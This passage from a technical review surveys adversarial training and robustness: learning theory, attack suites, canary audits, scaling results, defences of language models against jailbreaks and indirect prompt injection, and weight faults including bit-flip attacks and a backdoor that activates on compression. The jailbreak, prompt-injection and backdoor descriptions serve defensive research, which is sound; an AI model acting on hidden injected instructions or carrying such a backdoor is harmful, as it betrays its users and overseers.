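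The result depends on the data distribution. In the second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. Rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying removes any change smaller than 1, so robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. Linear classifiers without this rounding still need many more examples for robust learning. MNIST images are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is easier to achieve on them than on photographs.

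### A simple class that no proper learner can learn robustly

Adversarial training is a proper learner, meaning that it must output a single model from the class it is learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that proper learning can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfectly robust model. This is the counterexample mentioned in the first section.

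The core of the construction uses 300 points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every classifier in the class labels all 300 points "+". For each choice of 100 of these points, the class has one classifier that fails near them. It labels one altered version of each of the 100 points "−" and everything else "+". No two classifiers use the same altered versions.

The VC dimension is 1 because at most one classifier labels any given input "−". Producing all four labellings of a pair of inputs would require two classifiers that label the first input "−", one that labels the second input "−" and one that labels it "+".

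Suppose the population consists of 200 of the 300 points, chosen at random, all with the correct label "+". The classifier that fails only near the other 100 points has a robust error of zero. The learner gets 100 examples, so it sees at most 100 of the 200 points. Whichever classifier it outputs fails near exactly 100 of the 300 points. Even if it has seen none of those 100, at least half of the unseen points belong to the population, so on average at least 50 of the 200 population points are vulnerable. The expected robust error is therefore at least 25%.

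The difficulty here is that the training data don't help the learner choose among the many classifiers that fit them. The examples show only that the 300 points have the label "+", which every classifier in the class already gives them. The difficulty remains even if the learner knows every perturbation set and can find a classifier with no worst-case errors on the training data, so it has nothing to do with computation.

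In this small case, a learner given more examples would eventually see all 200 points. To rule that out, Montasser and colleagues combine infinitely many such groups of points, one for each sample size, into a single class that still has VC dimension 1. Each classifier gives the wrong label to every point outside its own group. For any proper learner and any number of examples, there is then a population on which the learner's robust error is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

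A learner that can combine classifiers avoids the problem. At most one classifier in a group labels any given altered version "−", so a majority vote of any three of them is "+" throughout the perturbation sets of that group's points. Montasser and colleagues proved that every class of finite VC dimension is robustly learnable when the learner may combine classifiers, though their bound on the number of examples can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. The 2026 theorem on bagging improved the bound to linear growth.

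The construction relies on classifiers with isolated failures in arbitrary places, so it does not prove that adversarial training fails for neural networks. Robust empirical risk minimisation works if the robust losses themselves have a finite VC dimension, meaning there is a limit to how many examples can show every possible pattern of "robust" and "not robust" across the class. In the construction, the VC dimension of the robust losses is infinite. Justifying adversarial training through uniform convergence therefore requires a bound on the complexity of the robust losses, because a finite VC dimension for the class is not enough.

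### Asking for correctness on most perturbations

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) aims for probabilistic robustness, the easier target described in the first section. The paper measures it as the probability of a correct answer when normally distributed noise alters the input.

They derive a lower bound on this probability from the divergence between two distributions, one that describes the noise and one concentrated on inputs with a high loss. Writing out the divergence cancels most of the terms and leaves

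probability of a correct answer ≥ 1 − (average loss under the noise)/(smallest loss of any misclassified input).

This is Markov's inequality. The theorem assumes that the denominator is positive, which always holds for cross-entropy because the denominator is at least ln 2. An average loss of 0.06 therefore guarantees a correct answer under at least 91% of the noise.

If the denominator is treated as fixed, maximising the bound therefore means minimising the average loss under random noise. Zhang and colleagues do this indirectly, by generating adversarial examples and weighting each one in proportion to exp(−c × loss), where c is a constant. The weights correct for having searched for high losses. With c = 1, three altered inputs with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3 get 59%, 36% and 5% of the weight. Training on the worst case alone would put all the weight on the input with a loss of 3. With only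 a few samples the correction is imperfect, so in practice the method probably falls between noise training and adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues report that it consistently improved robustness to random noise.

The method does not protect against an adversary who looks for the remaining failures. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on MNIST with one-step attacks, training on random noise made little difference. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, and networks trained on two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size as the attack misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Adversarial training reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

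## Adversarial training under test

None of the bounds in the previous section gives a useful figure for a deep network trained on photographs. Researchers therefore measure robustness by attacking the trained model and counting the images it still gets right. A successful attack proves that the model fails on that image, but the model may still be vulnerable on the images it gets right, because an attack tries only a tiny part of the perturbation set and can miss a perturbation that works.

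### Standard attack suites

Most published scores come from AutoAttack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, list its parts:

- two versions of projected gradient ascent, with different losses
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. If two attacks each fool the model on 30% of the images, with no overlap, the robust accuracy is 40% rather than 70%. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends this way of scoring.

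Using two losses guards against a simple form of gradient masking. Suppose the correct class leads the others by 20 in the network's scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then proportional to about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can represent. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes no prediction, but the factor becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, which rounds to zero. The gradient then gives the attack no direction, and the network looks robust. AutoAttack's second loss divides one difference between scores by another, so multiplying the scores by ten leaves it unchanged.

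*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's designers re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. It also cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Attacks built for one defence

A fixed suite of attacks isn't tailored to how a new defence works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that researchers tuned the existing attacks against existing defences, so those attacks may fail on a new defence for reasons unrelated to robustness.

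For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the image. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gradient ascent makes no progress. An attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient without it, then test the altered image on the real system. The rounding even helps this attacker, because it can enlarge a change. A pixel value of 100 rounds to 96 and 108 rounds to 112, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 16.

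Many defences have failed in this way. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though their inventors had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Adversarial training was the exception among the eight defences from 2018 mentioned earlier. Better attacks have since lowered its scores, but not to zero.

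The most robust CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, applies the method from *MeanSparse* (2024) to an adversarially trained network. The method replaces internal features that are close to their average with the average itself, so small changes to those features have no effect. This could also mask gradients, so *MeanSparse* tested an adaptive attack that avoids the defence by penalising changes to the affected features. The attack lowered accuracy further than ordinary gradient ascent did, but the modified network remained clearly more robust than the unmodified one. The test used a ResNet-18, a far smaller network than the leaderboard entry, so it is only indirect evidence of that entry's robustness.

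### Planted canaries

A robust accuracy of 50% gives no indication of how easily the weakest predictions fail. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, a study from November 2026, looked for weak spots by creating them. Their audit has four steps:

1. Train a reference model, and find the training images that seem closest to a change of label.
2. Give each of these images a wrong label, namely the reference model's second choice. These are the canaries, and they make up 1% or 5% of the training set.
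3. Run adversarial training on the altered data.
4. For each canary that the new model classifies with the wrong label, search for a change of at most 8/255 that restores the true label.

The first step ranks the images by the true label's lead over the second choice, minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of that lead's gradient. For a linear model, this would be exactly the smallest lead an adversary can leave.

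The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1% canaries. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to misclassified examples. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Training | Attack success, ordinary images | Canaries learned | Learned canaries recovered | All canaries learned and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 36.8% | 67.4% | 91.1% | 61% |
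| MART | 35.5% | 80.6% | 88.6% | 71% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 98.0% | 64.3% | 63% |

With Mądry and colleagues' method, a change of only 4/255 recovered 61% of the learned canaries. Adding the canaries barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, so the usual evaluation does not detect these weak spots.

However, the 91.1% and the 36.8% measure different things. An ordinary attack moves a correctly classified image to a wrong label, whereas the audit moves a mislabelled image back to its true label, which the model has also learned from thousands of similar images. The result shows that wrong labels memorised in adversarial training are easy to undo, but not that correct predictions near a class boundary fail 91% of the time. Choosing images near the boundary explains only part of the difference. Under TRADES, Jung and Szyller still recovered 52% of the learned canaries when they picked both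 the images and their wrong labels at random.

Whether the audit separates methods with similar standard scores, as they argue it does, depends on which canaries the denominator includes. TRADES looks much better than Mądry and colleagues' method among the learned canaries, but the two are almost equal over all planted canaries.

Jung and Szyller also audited two kinds of certified model. No change within a canary's certified radius restored its true label, as the proofs guarantee. But the radii were much smaller for canaries than for ordinary images, averaging 0.061 compared with 0.449 for one method.

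### Leaderboard scores and their price

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with that of ordinary models. The "cost" column shows the average drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points, relative to an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. The last column describes the most robust entry.

| Data set and limit | Models | Mean clean | Mean robust | Cost | Best entry, clean / robust |
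|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 93.6% / 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 95.5% / 87.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 75.1% / 44.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 78.8% / 62.1% |

Robust error is the clean error plus the share of images that the model classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one. The best CIFAR-10 entry has a robust error of 24.7%, of which 6.4 points are clean error and 18.3 points come from attacks. AutoAttack can therefore still make this model misclassify about one in five of the images it otherwise classifies correctly.

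The figures for ordinary accuracy lost to adversarial training are less precise than their decimals suggest. For 94 of the 184 models that Bunzel could match, no ordinary accuracy was available for the exact architecture, so Bunzel used a related one. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but this is based on just ten models. On the other tracks, the loss changes by at most about half a point. Bunzel also took the ordinary accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the models. About a quarter of the 98 CIFAR-10 models used extra training data, which their ordinary counterparts may not have had, so the true loss could be higher.

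Robust models trail the best ordinary model for each data set by an average of 7.7 to 29.5 points. The ordinary models also benefit from better architectures and much more data, so this gap measures the total accuracy someone gives up by choosing a robust model over the best one available.

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and two results outside Bunzel's figures are better in at least one respect. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust and 83.9% clean accuracy, about nine and five points above the best entry. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. This is slightly below the record, but their clean accuracy of 95.76% is two points above the record model's. On CIFAR-100, their robust accuracy was within a point of the record, and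 their clean accuracy was 82.45%, compared with 75.13% for the record model.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary training can often continue for a long time without reducing test accuracy. In adversarial training, however, robust accuracy on test images typically peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then falls, as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Meanwhile, robust error on the training images keeps falling. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), this robust overfitting is severe at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 and fairly mild at 2/255.

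*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked individual test images from the best point in training to the end. With standard adversarial training, 10.2% of the images were robust at the best point but not at the end, compared with 7.3% with TRADES. The final model still classified these images correctly without an attack, so clean accuracy does little to reveal the loss of robustness. The paper attributes the loss to the network memorising noise in the training images, which bends the decision boundary closer to some test images without putting them on the wrong side.

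The usual remedy is to save the model regularly and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. This remains necessary with a better optimiser. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) tested Muon, a recent algorithm for updating the weights, which reached 40–44% robust accuracy within 10 to 15 epochs, while standard stochastic gradient descent was still at 25–35%. Robust accuracy still declined late in several runs. This accuracy counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly under attacks in several norms, and the paper recommends choosing the saved version by that combined measure.

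One-step training has a more abrupt failure, known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) saved the weights every 100 batches and found that accuracy against a ten-step attack dropped from 44% to 11%. The steepest part of the drop took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse, and the model kept resisting the one-step attack used in training, so neither measure revealed the problem. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Mądry and colleagues' network trained on one-step attacks had ended up in the same collapsed state.

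### More data and larger models

More training images reduce overfitting and raise both kinds of accuracy. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) on different mixtures of CIFAR-10 and 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. The last column gives accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
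|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

They kept the final weights of each run instead of stopping early. With enough generated images, they could train a larger transformer for 10,000 epochs, each the size of CIFAR-10, and still gain robustness. Small networks remain far behind. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists two established methods on PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, one from 2020 with 50.1% robust accuracy and one from 2023 with 49.4%. Most of the progress on the leaderboard therefore seems to come from scale rather than from new training objectives.

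Wang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet show how model size and data interact. To reduce computation, they trained first on small versions of the images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. For captioned web images without class labels, they trained the network to match each altered image to its caption. The attack in the table below is 20-step gradient ascent at 4/255, and the training data in every row includes the 1.28 million standard ImageNet images.

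| Transformer | Additional images | Images processed in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 0.29 billion | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Large | none | 0.29 billion | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| Huge | none | 0.29 billion | 76.5% | 54.9% |
| Large | 13 million | 0.29 billion | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| Large | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| Huge | 13 million | 0.83 billion | 79.0% | 60.5% |
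| Large | 400 million | 2.6 billion | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| Huge | 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Moving from the Large to the Huge transformer raised robust accuracy by only 0.2 points without additional images, but by 2.2 points with 13 million of them. More varied images helped even when the amount of training stayed the same.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated where this leads on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the formula

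loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The first two terms shrink with scale. E remains however large the model and the data set become, and it depends on the quality of the generated images. Even with images as good as real ones, the fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Their own best model reached 74% and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that 90% would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors they considered.

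That figure is an extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude, so the conclusion that scale alone is impractical is more reliable than the exact number of years. The formula also describes only one family of convolutional networks and one training recipe, and better methods could scale differently.

In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to classify AutoAttack images that had fooled the best model. From the answers, they estimate that about 10% of all attacked test images, including those the model classified correctly, no longer fit their original label. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" on one image after the attack had altered it. Scoring a model as wrong on such an image penalises it for a reasonable answer. Perturbations of up to 8/255 can therefore change what these tiny images show, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible goal.

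### Perturbations absent from training

Wang and colleagues' results agree with the earlier benchmark, where robustness to one norm mostly went with robustness to another, and not with the earlier case where the two conflicted. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, was trained only against changes of up to 4/255 per input value. It kept 71.0% accuracy against those changes and 70.4% against changes of Euclidean length 2, but only 46.7% against changes whose absolute values sum to 75. The best earlier models trained the same way had reached 56.2% and 33.8% on the last two tests.

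The geometry helps explain the difference. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of Euclidean length 2, spread evenly, alters each value by only 1.3/255, well inside the limit used in training. The attacker has to concentrate the change on fewer values to exceed that limit. A total change of 75 can be concentrated far more, altering each of 75 values by up to about 64 times the training limit.

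Wider tests are less encouraging. Talluri describes a benchmark of 16 defended models, nine types of attack and 20 attack strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst attack for each model, accuracy was lower than random guessing.

Robustness may not transfer even between perturbations that look similar. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs, half of which had a semi-transparent geometric mask laid over them. The networks became robust to masks of a different shape, but not to masks in new colours. By contrast, six human volunteers classified more than 93% of a set of masked images correctly at every level of opacity.

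The same study tested 36 models on masks, image corruptions, artistic renditions and similar changes. On average, the share of correctly classified images that models got wrong after these changes fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 for each tenfold increase in model size. Larger models also tended to have more data, so these figures don't fully separate the effects of data and size. The changes also weren't worst-case, because nobody searched for the ones most likely to make each model fail.

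Robustness can also drop on classes not seen in training. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) presents ADAPT, which keeps a vision-language model fixed and adversarially trains only the prompt that accompanies the image. Averaged over 11 data sets at 4/255, robust accuracy was 27.5% on the training classes and 15.7% on new ones. Clean accuracy was also lower on the new classes, at 39.0% compared with 60.0%. Robust accuracy was 46% of clean accuracy on the training classes and 40% on the new ones, so most of the drop comes from the model recognising new classes less well even without an attack. An attack designed for ADAPT lowered robust accuracy to 23.6% on the training classes and 13.7% on the new ones.

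### Is the accuracy cost unavoidable?

Bunzel's figures show that current robust models are less accurate on clean images. For some data, this is unavoidable for any robust model, though the figures alone don't establish that.

In 2019, Tsipras and colleagues analysed data with one strong feature and many weak ones, as in Tramèr and Boneh's two-class task. Suppose the strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and 100 independent weak features each have a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.6 can shift each weak feature's mean from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, which makes a classifier that relies on their average wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature keeps its sign under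 the same attack, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the adversary.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this example, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 9% robust accuracy. More data or a larger model can't raise this limit, because the adversary makes examples of one class look statistically like examples of the other.

The opposing argument is that, for photographs, accuracy and robustness can't conflict in principle. If no change in the perturbation set alters what an image shows, a classifier that got every original and perturbed image right would have neither clean error nor robust error. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the conflict comes from the definition of robustness, which requires the same answer throughout the perturbation set even where the right answer changes. Bartoldson and colleagues' images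 that no longer fit their labels are examples of such changes.

Measurements suggest that at least some of the loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, generated images raised clean accuracy by 17 points and robust accuracy by about as much. They also lowered the TRADES constant β, which sets how much weight training gives to stable predictions, from 5 to 3. This improved clean accuracy from 93.4% to 94.4% and robust accuracy from 71.0% to 71.3%. Combining models can also help. One leaderboard entry, MixedNUTS, mixes a robust classifier with an ordinary one and has the highest clean accuracy, 95.2%, of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the first row of Bunzel's results.

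Other choices trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy, at least for a given model and data set. When Wang and colleagues used three attack steps instead of one during fine-tuning, robust accuracy rose from 50.6% to 52.5% and clean accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.0%.

The theorem shows that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable for certain distributions, but nobody has shown that natural images follow one of them. Still, no robust model has matched the accuracy of the best ordinary models. Training on extra data has narrowed the gap, which makes the theorem alone an unconvincing explanation for it, but the gap remains large on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

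### Language models

Adversarial training is harder to apply to language models because text has no agreed perturbation set. For images, limiting how much each pixel can change is a workable, if imperfect, way to keep the picture looking the same to a person. Text has no comparable measure of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a request can be completely reworded without changing its purpose.

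*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give harmful answers it would normally refuse, and sorts them into seven types. They range from reordered words and extra spaces to role-play, rewriting by another language model, and conversations that build up over several turns. No small ball around the original request contains all of these. Failure is also less clearly defined than it is for an image classifier, whose answer either matches the label or doesn't. A person or another model has to judge whether a piece of text fulfils a harmful request.

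Training on attack prompts replaces the perturbation set with whatever an attack can find:

1. Start with requests that the model should refuse, and use an attack algorithm or another language model to find versions that it answers.
2. Train the model to refuse those versions.
3. Include ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model that refused everything would otherwise score perfectly.
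4. Attack the updated model and repeat.

The search in the first step takes a lot of compute. An image attack can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, but a text attack has to swap one whole word fragment, or token, for another. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000.

Perturbing the model's internal representations avoids this difficulty. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, which its layers then transform. Let h be these numbers at some layer. The attack adds a change r of limited length to h, and training solves

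minimise over w: average over harmful requests of [ max over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of −ln p(refusal | h + r) ] + average over ordinary requests of [ −ln p(helpful answer) ].

Since r can vary continuously, projected gradient ascent works as it does for images. The perturbation set is precisely defined but has no precise relation to real attacks. Some values of h + r correspond to no possible text, so training may partly target harmless cases. A clever rewrite of a prompt may also move h much further than ε. Low loss on this objective therefore guarantees nothing about a given set of prompts, even if the inner search were exact.

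Xu and colleagues describe fine-tuning, which includes both approaches, as one of the most common types of defence. It adds little overhead when the model is in use and can help the model resist many kinds of attack without further intervention. But each model needs its own training run, with suitable data and considerable computation.

Recent gains are easiest to measure in models that accept images along with text, because the attacker can again change pixel values within a stated limit. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of the vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5. The original had no adversarial training and was not robust to attacked images. The second had an image encoder adversarially fine-tuned on ImageNet. The third used adversarial training both in pretraining the encoder on web-scale data and in later training the model to follow instructions about images. Robustness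 increased markedly with the amount of adversarial training. The attacks altered only images, so the results don't show that the models would resist a cleverly worded request.

For text attacks, the main difficulty is again the quality of the tests. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) covers attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. It notes that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defence, and argues for testing with attacks optimised against the defence in place. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reported that adaptive attacks fully or substantially defeated all twelve language-model defences it tested. Those defences relied on a variety of mechanisms, so the result is a warning about how researchers test defences in general and doesn't measure adversarial training specifically.

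## Noise, faults and worst-case changes in a model's weights

A model's weights can change after training when engineers round them to save memory, faulty hardware corrupts them, or attackers alter them. Dropout seems like a natural remedy because it already deletes random parts of the network during training.

### How weights change after training

Rounding, or quantisation, stores each weight as an integer multiplied by a step size. With m bits and weights between −q and q, the step is q/(2^(m−1) − 1). For q = 0.5, this is about 0.004 with 8 bits and 0.07 with 4 bits. Rounding to the nearest multiple of the step moves a weight by at most half a step. The rounded weights stay fixed, so developers can test the rounded model before using it.

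Memory errors can change a weight much more than rounding does. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* that lowering a chip's voltage saves energy but makes the share of wrong bits rise exponentially. Accepting 1% wrong bits saves about 30% of the memory's energy. Common error-correcting codes can't repair two wrong bits in the same 64-bit word, and at this error rate 13.5% of words have at least two. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps, or 256 times the largest rounding error. In a 32-bit floating-point weight, flipping one bit can turn 0.078 into about 10³⁷.

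Some experimental chips store weights as electrical resistances, which drift because of heat, electrical noise and manufacturing differences. *BayesFT* (Ye, Mei and colleagues, 2022) models this drift by multiplying each weight by e^λ, where λ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For σ = 0.5, about two thirds of the weights are between 61% and 165% of their intended values.

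Attackers can flip bits in a model's memory without accessing it directly. In a Rowhammer attack, they repeatedly access one row of memory until electrical leakage changes a bit in a neighbouring row. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which attacking a quantised network took an average of one well-chosen bit flip.

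Routine compression can activate a backdoor hidden in a model. In *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, Evans and Tanner (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 so that compressing its last layer would do this. The model gave inputs containing the backdoor's trigger the attacker's label 10% of the time before compression, about as often as chance, and 98.4% of the time afterwards. Accuracy on clean inputs fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%.

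### Average and worst-case sensitivity

Let L(w) be the model's loss with weights w, and let v be a change to them. Two measures of sensitivity are:

- **average:** the expected value of L(w + v) − L(w), for v drawn from a stated distribution
- **worst-case:** the maximum of L(w + v) − L(w) over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

Testers can estimate the average effect of random weight errors by sampling. Stutz and colleagues used 50 random error patterns for each error rate. Finding the worst case usually requires a search, as it does for changes to inputs.

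Random and worst-case changes to the weights can have very different effects on the loss, even when they are the same length. At a minimum of the loss, a small change of Euclidean length ρ in a random direction raises the loss on average by about ½ρ² times the average curvature, while the worst change of that length raises it by about ½ρ² times the largest curvature. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.1 in all the others. For ρ = 0.1, the average increase is about 0.001 and the worst is 0.5.

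Chosen bit errors also do far more damage than random ones. Stutz and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 5.5 million weights of 8 bits each. Flipping a random 1% of the bits, about 440,000, raised the test error from 4.3% to 32%. When the network had no special training, at most 320 chosen flips raised the error above 90%, which is no better than guessing.

### Early evidence on dropout

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2017), in *On The Robustness of a Neural Network*, studied units that fail and output zero. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that the failure of k randomly chosen units changes the output by at most

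k × C × (mean absolute outgoing weight)

on average, where C is the largest output a unit can produce. With C = 1 and a mean absolute weight of 0.05, three failures change the output by at most 0.15 on average. In deeper networks, the bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers between the failure and the output.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also trained small networks on MNIST with dropout rates from 0 to 0.3, and higher rates gave smaller measured errors when units failed. Testing every combination of up to five failures among 48 units on every image took about two months. The bound applies regardless of how the network was trained. They noted that no theory at the time predicted dropout's effect on fault tolerance.

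Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, compared dropout with training on the expected fault. They studied convolutional networks, whose layers produce many channels, each a grid of values computed by one filter. A hardware fault can leave a whole channel, or the same pixel position in every channel, stuck at one value. These faults appear in a layer's outputs, but a bad bit in the weight memory can cause them.

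Fault-aware training injects such faults at random while the network learns. Channel dropout sets randomly chosen channels to zero. The table gives the lowest CIFAR-10 accuracy under any single fault for a network with one-bit weights and activations. Without faults, the network's accuracy was about 84–85% with every training method.

| Training | One channel stuck | One pixel position stuck |
|---|---|---|
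| Standard | 50.8% | 79.8% |
| Channel dropout | 80.1% | 81.1% |
| Faults of the type tested | 81.3% | 83.6% |

The network has 1,920 channels, and each can be stuck at either of two values, so 3,840 tests cover every fault in a single channel. These minimum accuracies are therefore true worst cases for the test images, unlike robust accuracies measured by attacking the inputs.

In four other networks, which used more bits, channel dropout did slightly better than fault-aware training against stuck channels. But at the best injection rate the paper reports, fault-aware training beat dropout in one of the four. Against stuck pixels, fault-aware training did better in all three networks tested, by 2.5 to 4.3 percentage points.

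Ye and colleagues found that dropout also helped a small MNIST network tolerate drifting weights, whereas normalisation layers and extra depth made drift more harmful. They then developed a method that searches for the best dropout rate in each layer. A small MNIST network trained this way lost no accuracy up to σ = 0.6, while the accuracy of competing methods began to fall sharply at around 0.2. By their description, the algorithm also trains the weights on simulated drift, so dropout may not account for all of the improvement. Their earlier comparison of networks with and without dropout is better evidence of dropout's own effect.

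### Why training on the expected fault usually works best

Fault-aware training minimises the average loss under the faults it injects, which is the loss that matters if the same faults occur in use. Dropout minimises the average loss under a different kind of noise, which inserts only zeros and scales up the surviving values. Channel dropout never disables one pixel position across all channels, which probably explains its weaker results on that fault. Zahid and colleagues were surprised that channel dropout worked against channels stuck at large values, and they did not explain why it did.

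Later tests also support training on the expected fault. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) found that this training let the MobileNetV2 network withstand three times as many faults for a 1% loss of accuracy, without reducing its accuracy when there were no faults. *Regularization-based Framework for Quantization-, Fault- and Variability-Aware Training* (2025) added a penalty for faults to the training loss and moved each weight to the nearest value its stuck bits allowed. Its 4-bit CIFAR-10 network tolerated up to 20% faulty bits.

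The same approach works for missing inputs. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) trained an event detector with randomly missing sensors. When four of its eight sensors failed, its AUC (the probability of scoring a real event above a non-event) was 0.982, compared with 0.741 without this training. When seven failed, this training helped little because a single sensor carried too little information.

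Training a network on one fixed pattern of faults can leave it vulnerable to other patterns. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on a fixed pattern of bit errors covering 2.5% of the bits. Its test error was 7.4% with that pattern but 61.6% with random patterns at the same rate. A similar network did worse with only some of the errors from its training pattern than with all of them. Drawing new random errors at every training step avoided this problem, and the resulting networks also tolerated error patterns measured on real chips.

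Much of the improvement came from clipping, which limits the size of each weight during training. The table shows test error for 8-bit networks on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No bit errors | 1% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding only | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| Clipping in each layer | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| Clipping and random bit errors | 4.6% | 6.4% |

Clipping prevents the network from relying on a few large weights, so its predictions have to depend on many smaller ones. To test this explanation, Stutz and colleagues lowered the confidence the network had to reach in training, which removes the pressure to use many weights. With milder clipping, this raised the error from 13.1% to 29.4% when 1% of bits were flipped.

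### Can dropout networks lose 15–20% of their units?

Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, claim that networks trained with a dropout rate of 0.5 keep acceptable accuracy until about 15–20% of a layer's units fail. They present this as a theorem, but the argument for the threshold is only heuristic.

Another of their theorems states that the expected change in the output after losing one unit is bounded. The proof is a sketch and gives no value for the bound. For bounded inputs, the statement holds for any ordinary network with finite weights, whether or not it was trained with dropout.

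They explain the threshold by arguing that a network missing fewer than 15–20% of its units resembles the subnetworks seen in training. But a dropout rate of 0.5 typically removes half the units, and in a layer of ten units it removes two or fewer only about 5% of the time. The argument therefore doesn't explain why problems would begin at 20%.

Their experiments do support a benefit from dropout. They used a network with two hidden layers of ten units each and an artificial regression task. The table shows mean squared error.

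| Failed units | With dropout | Without dropout |
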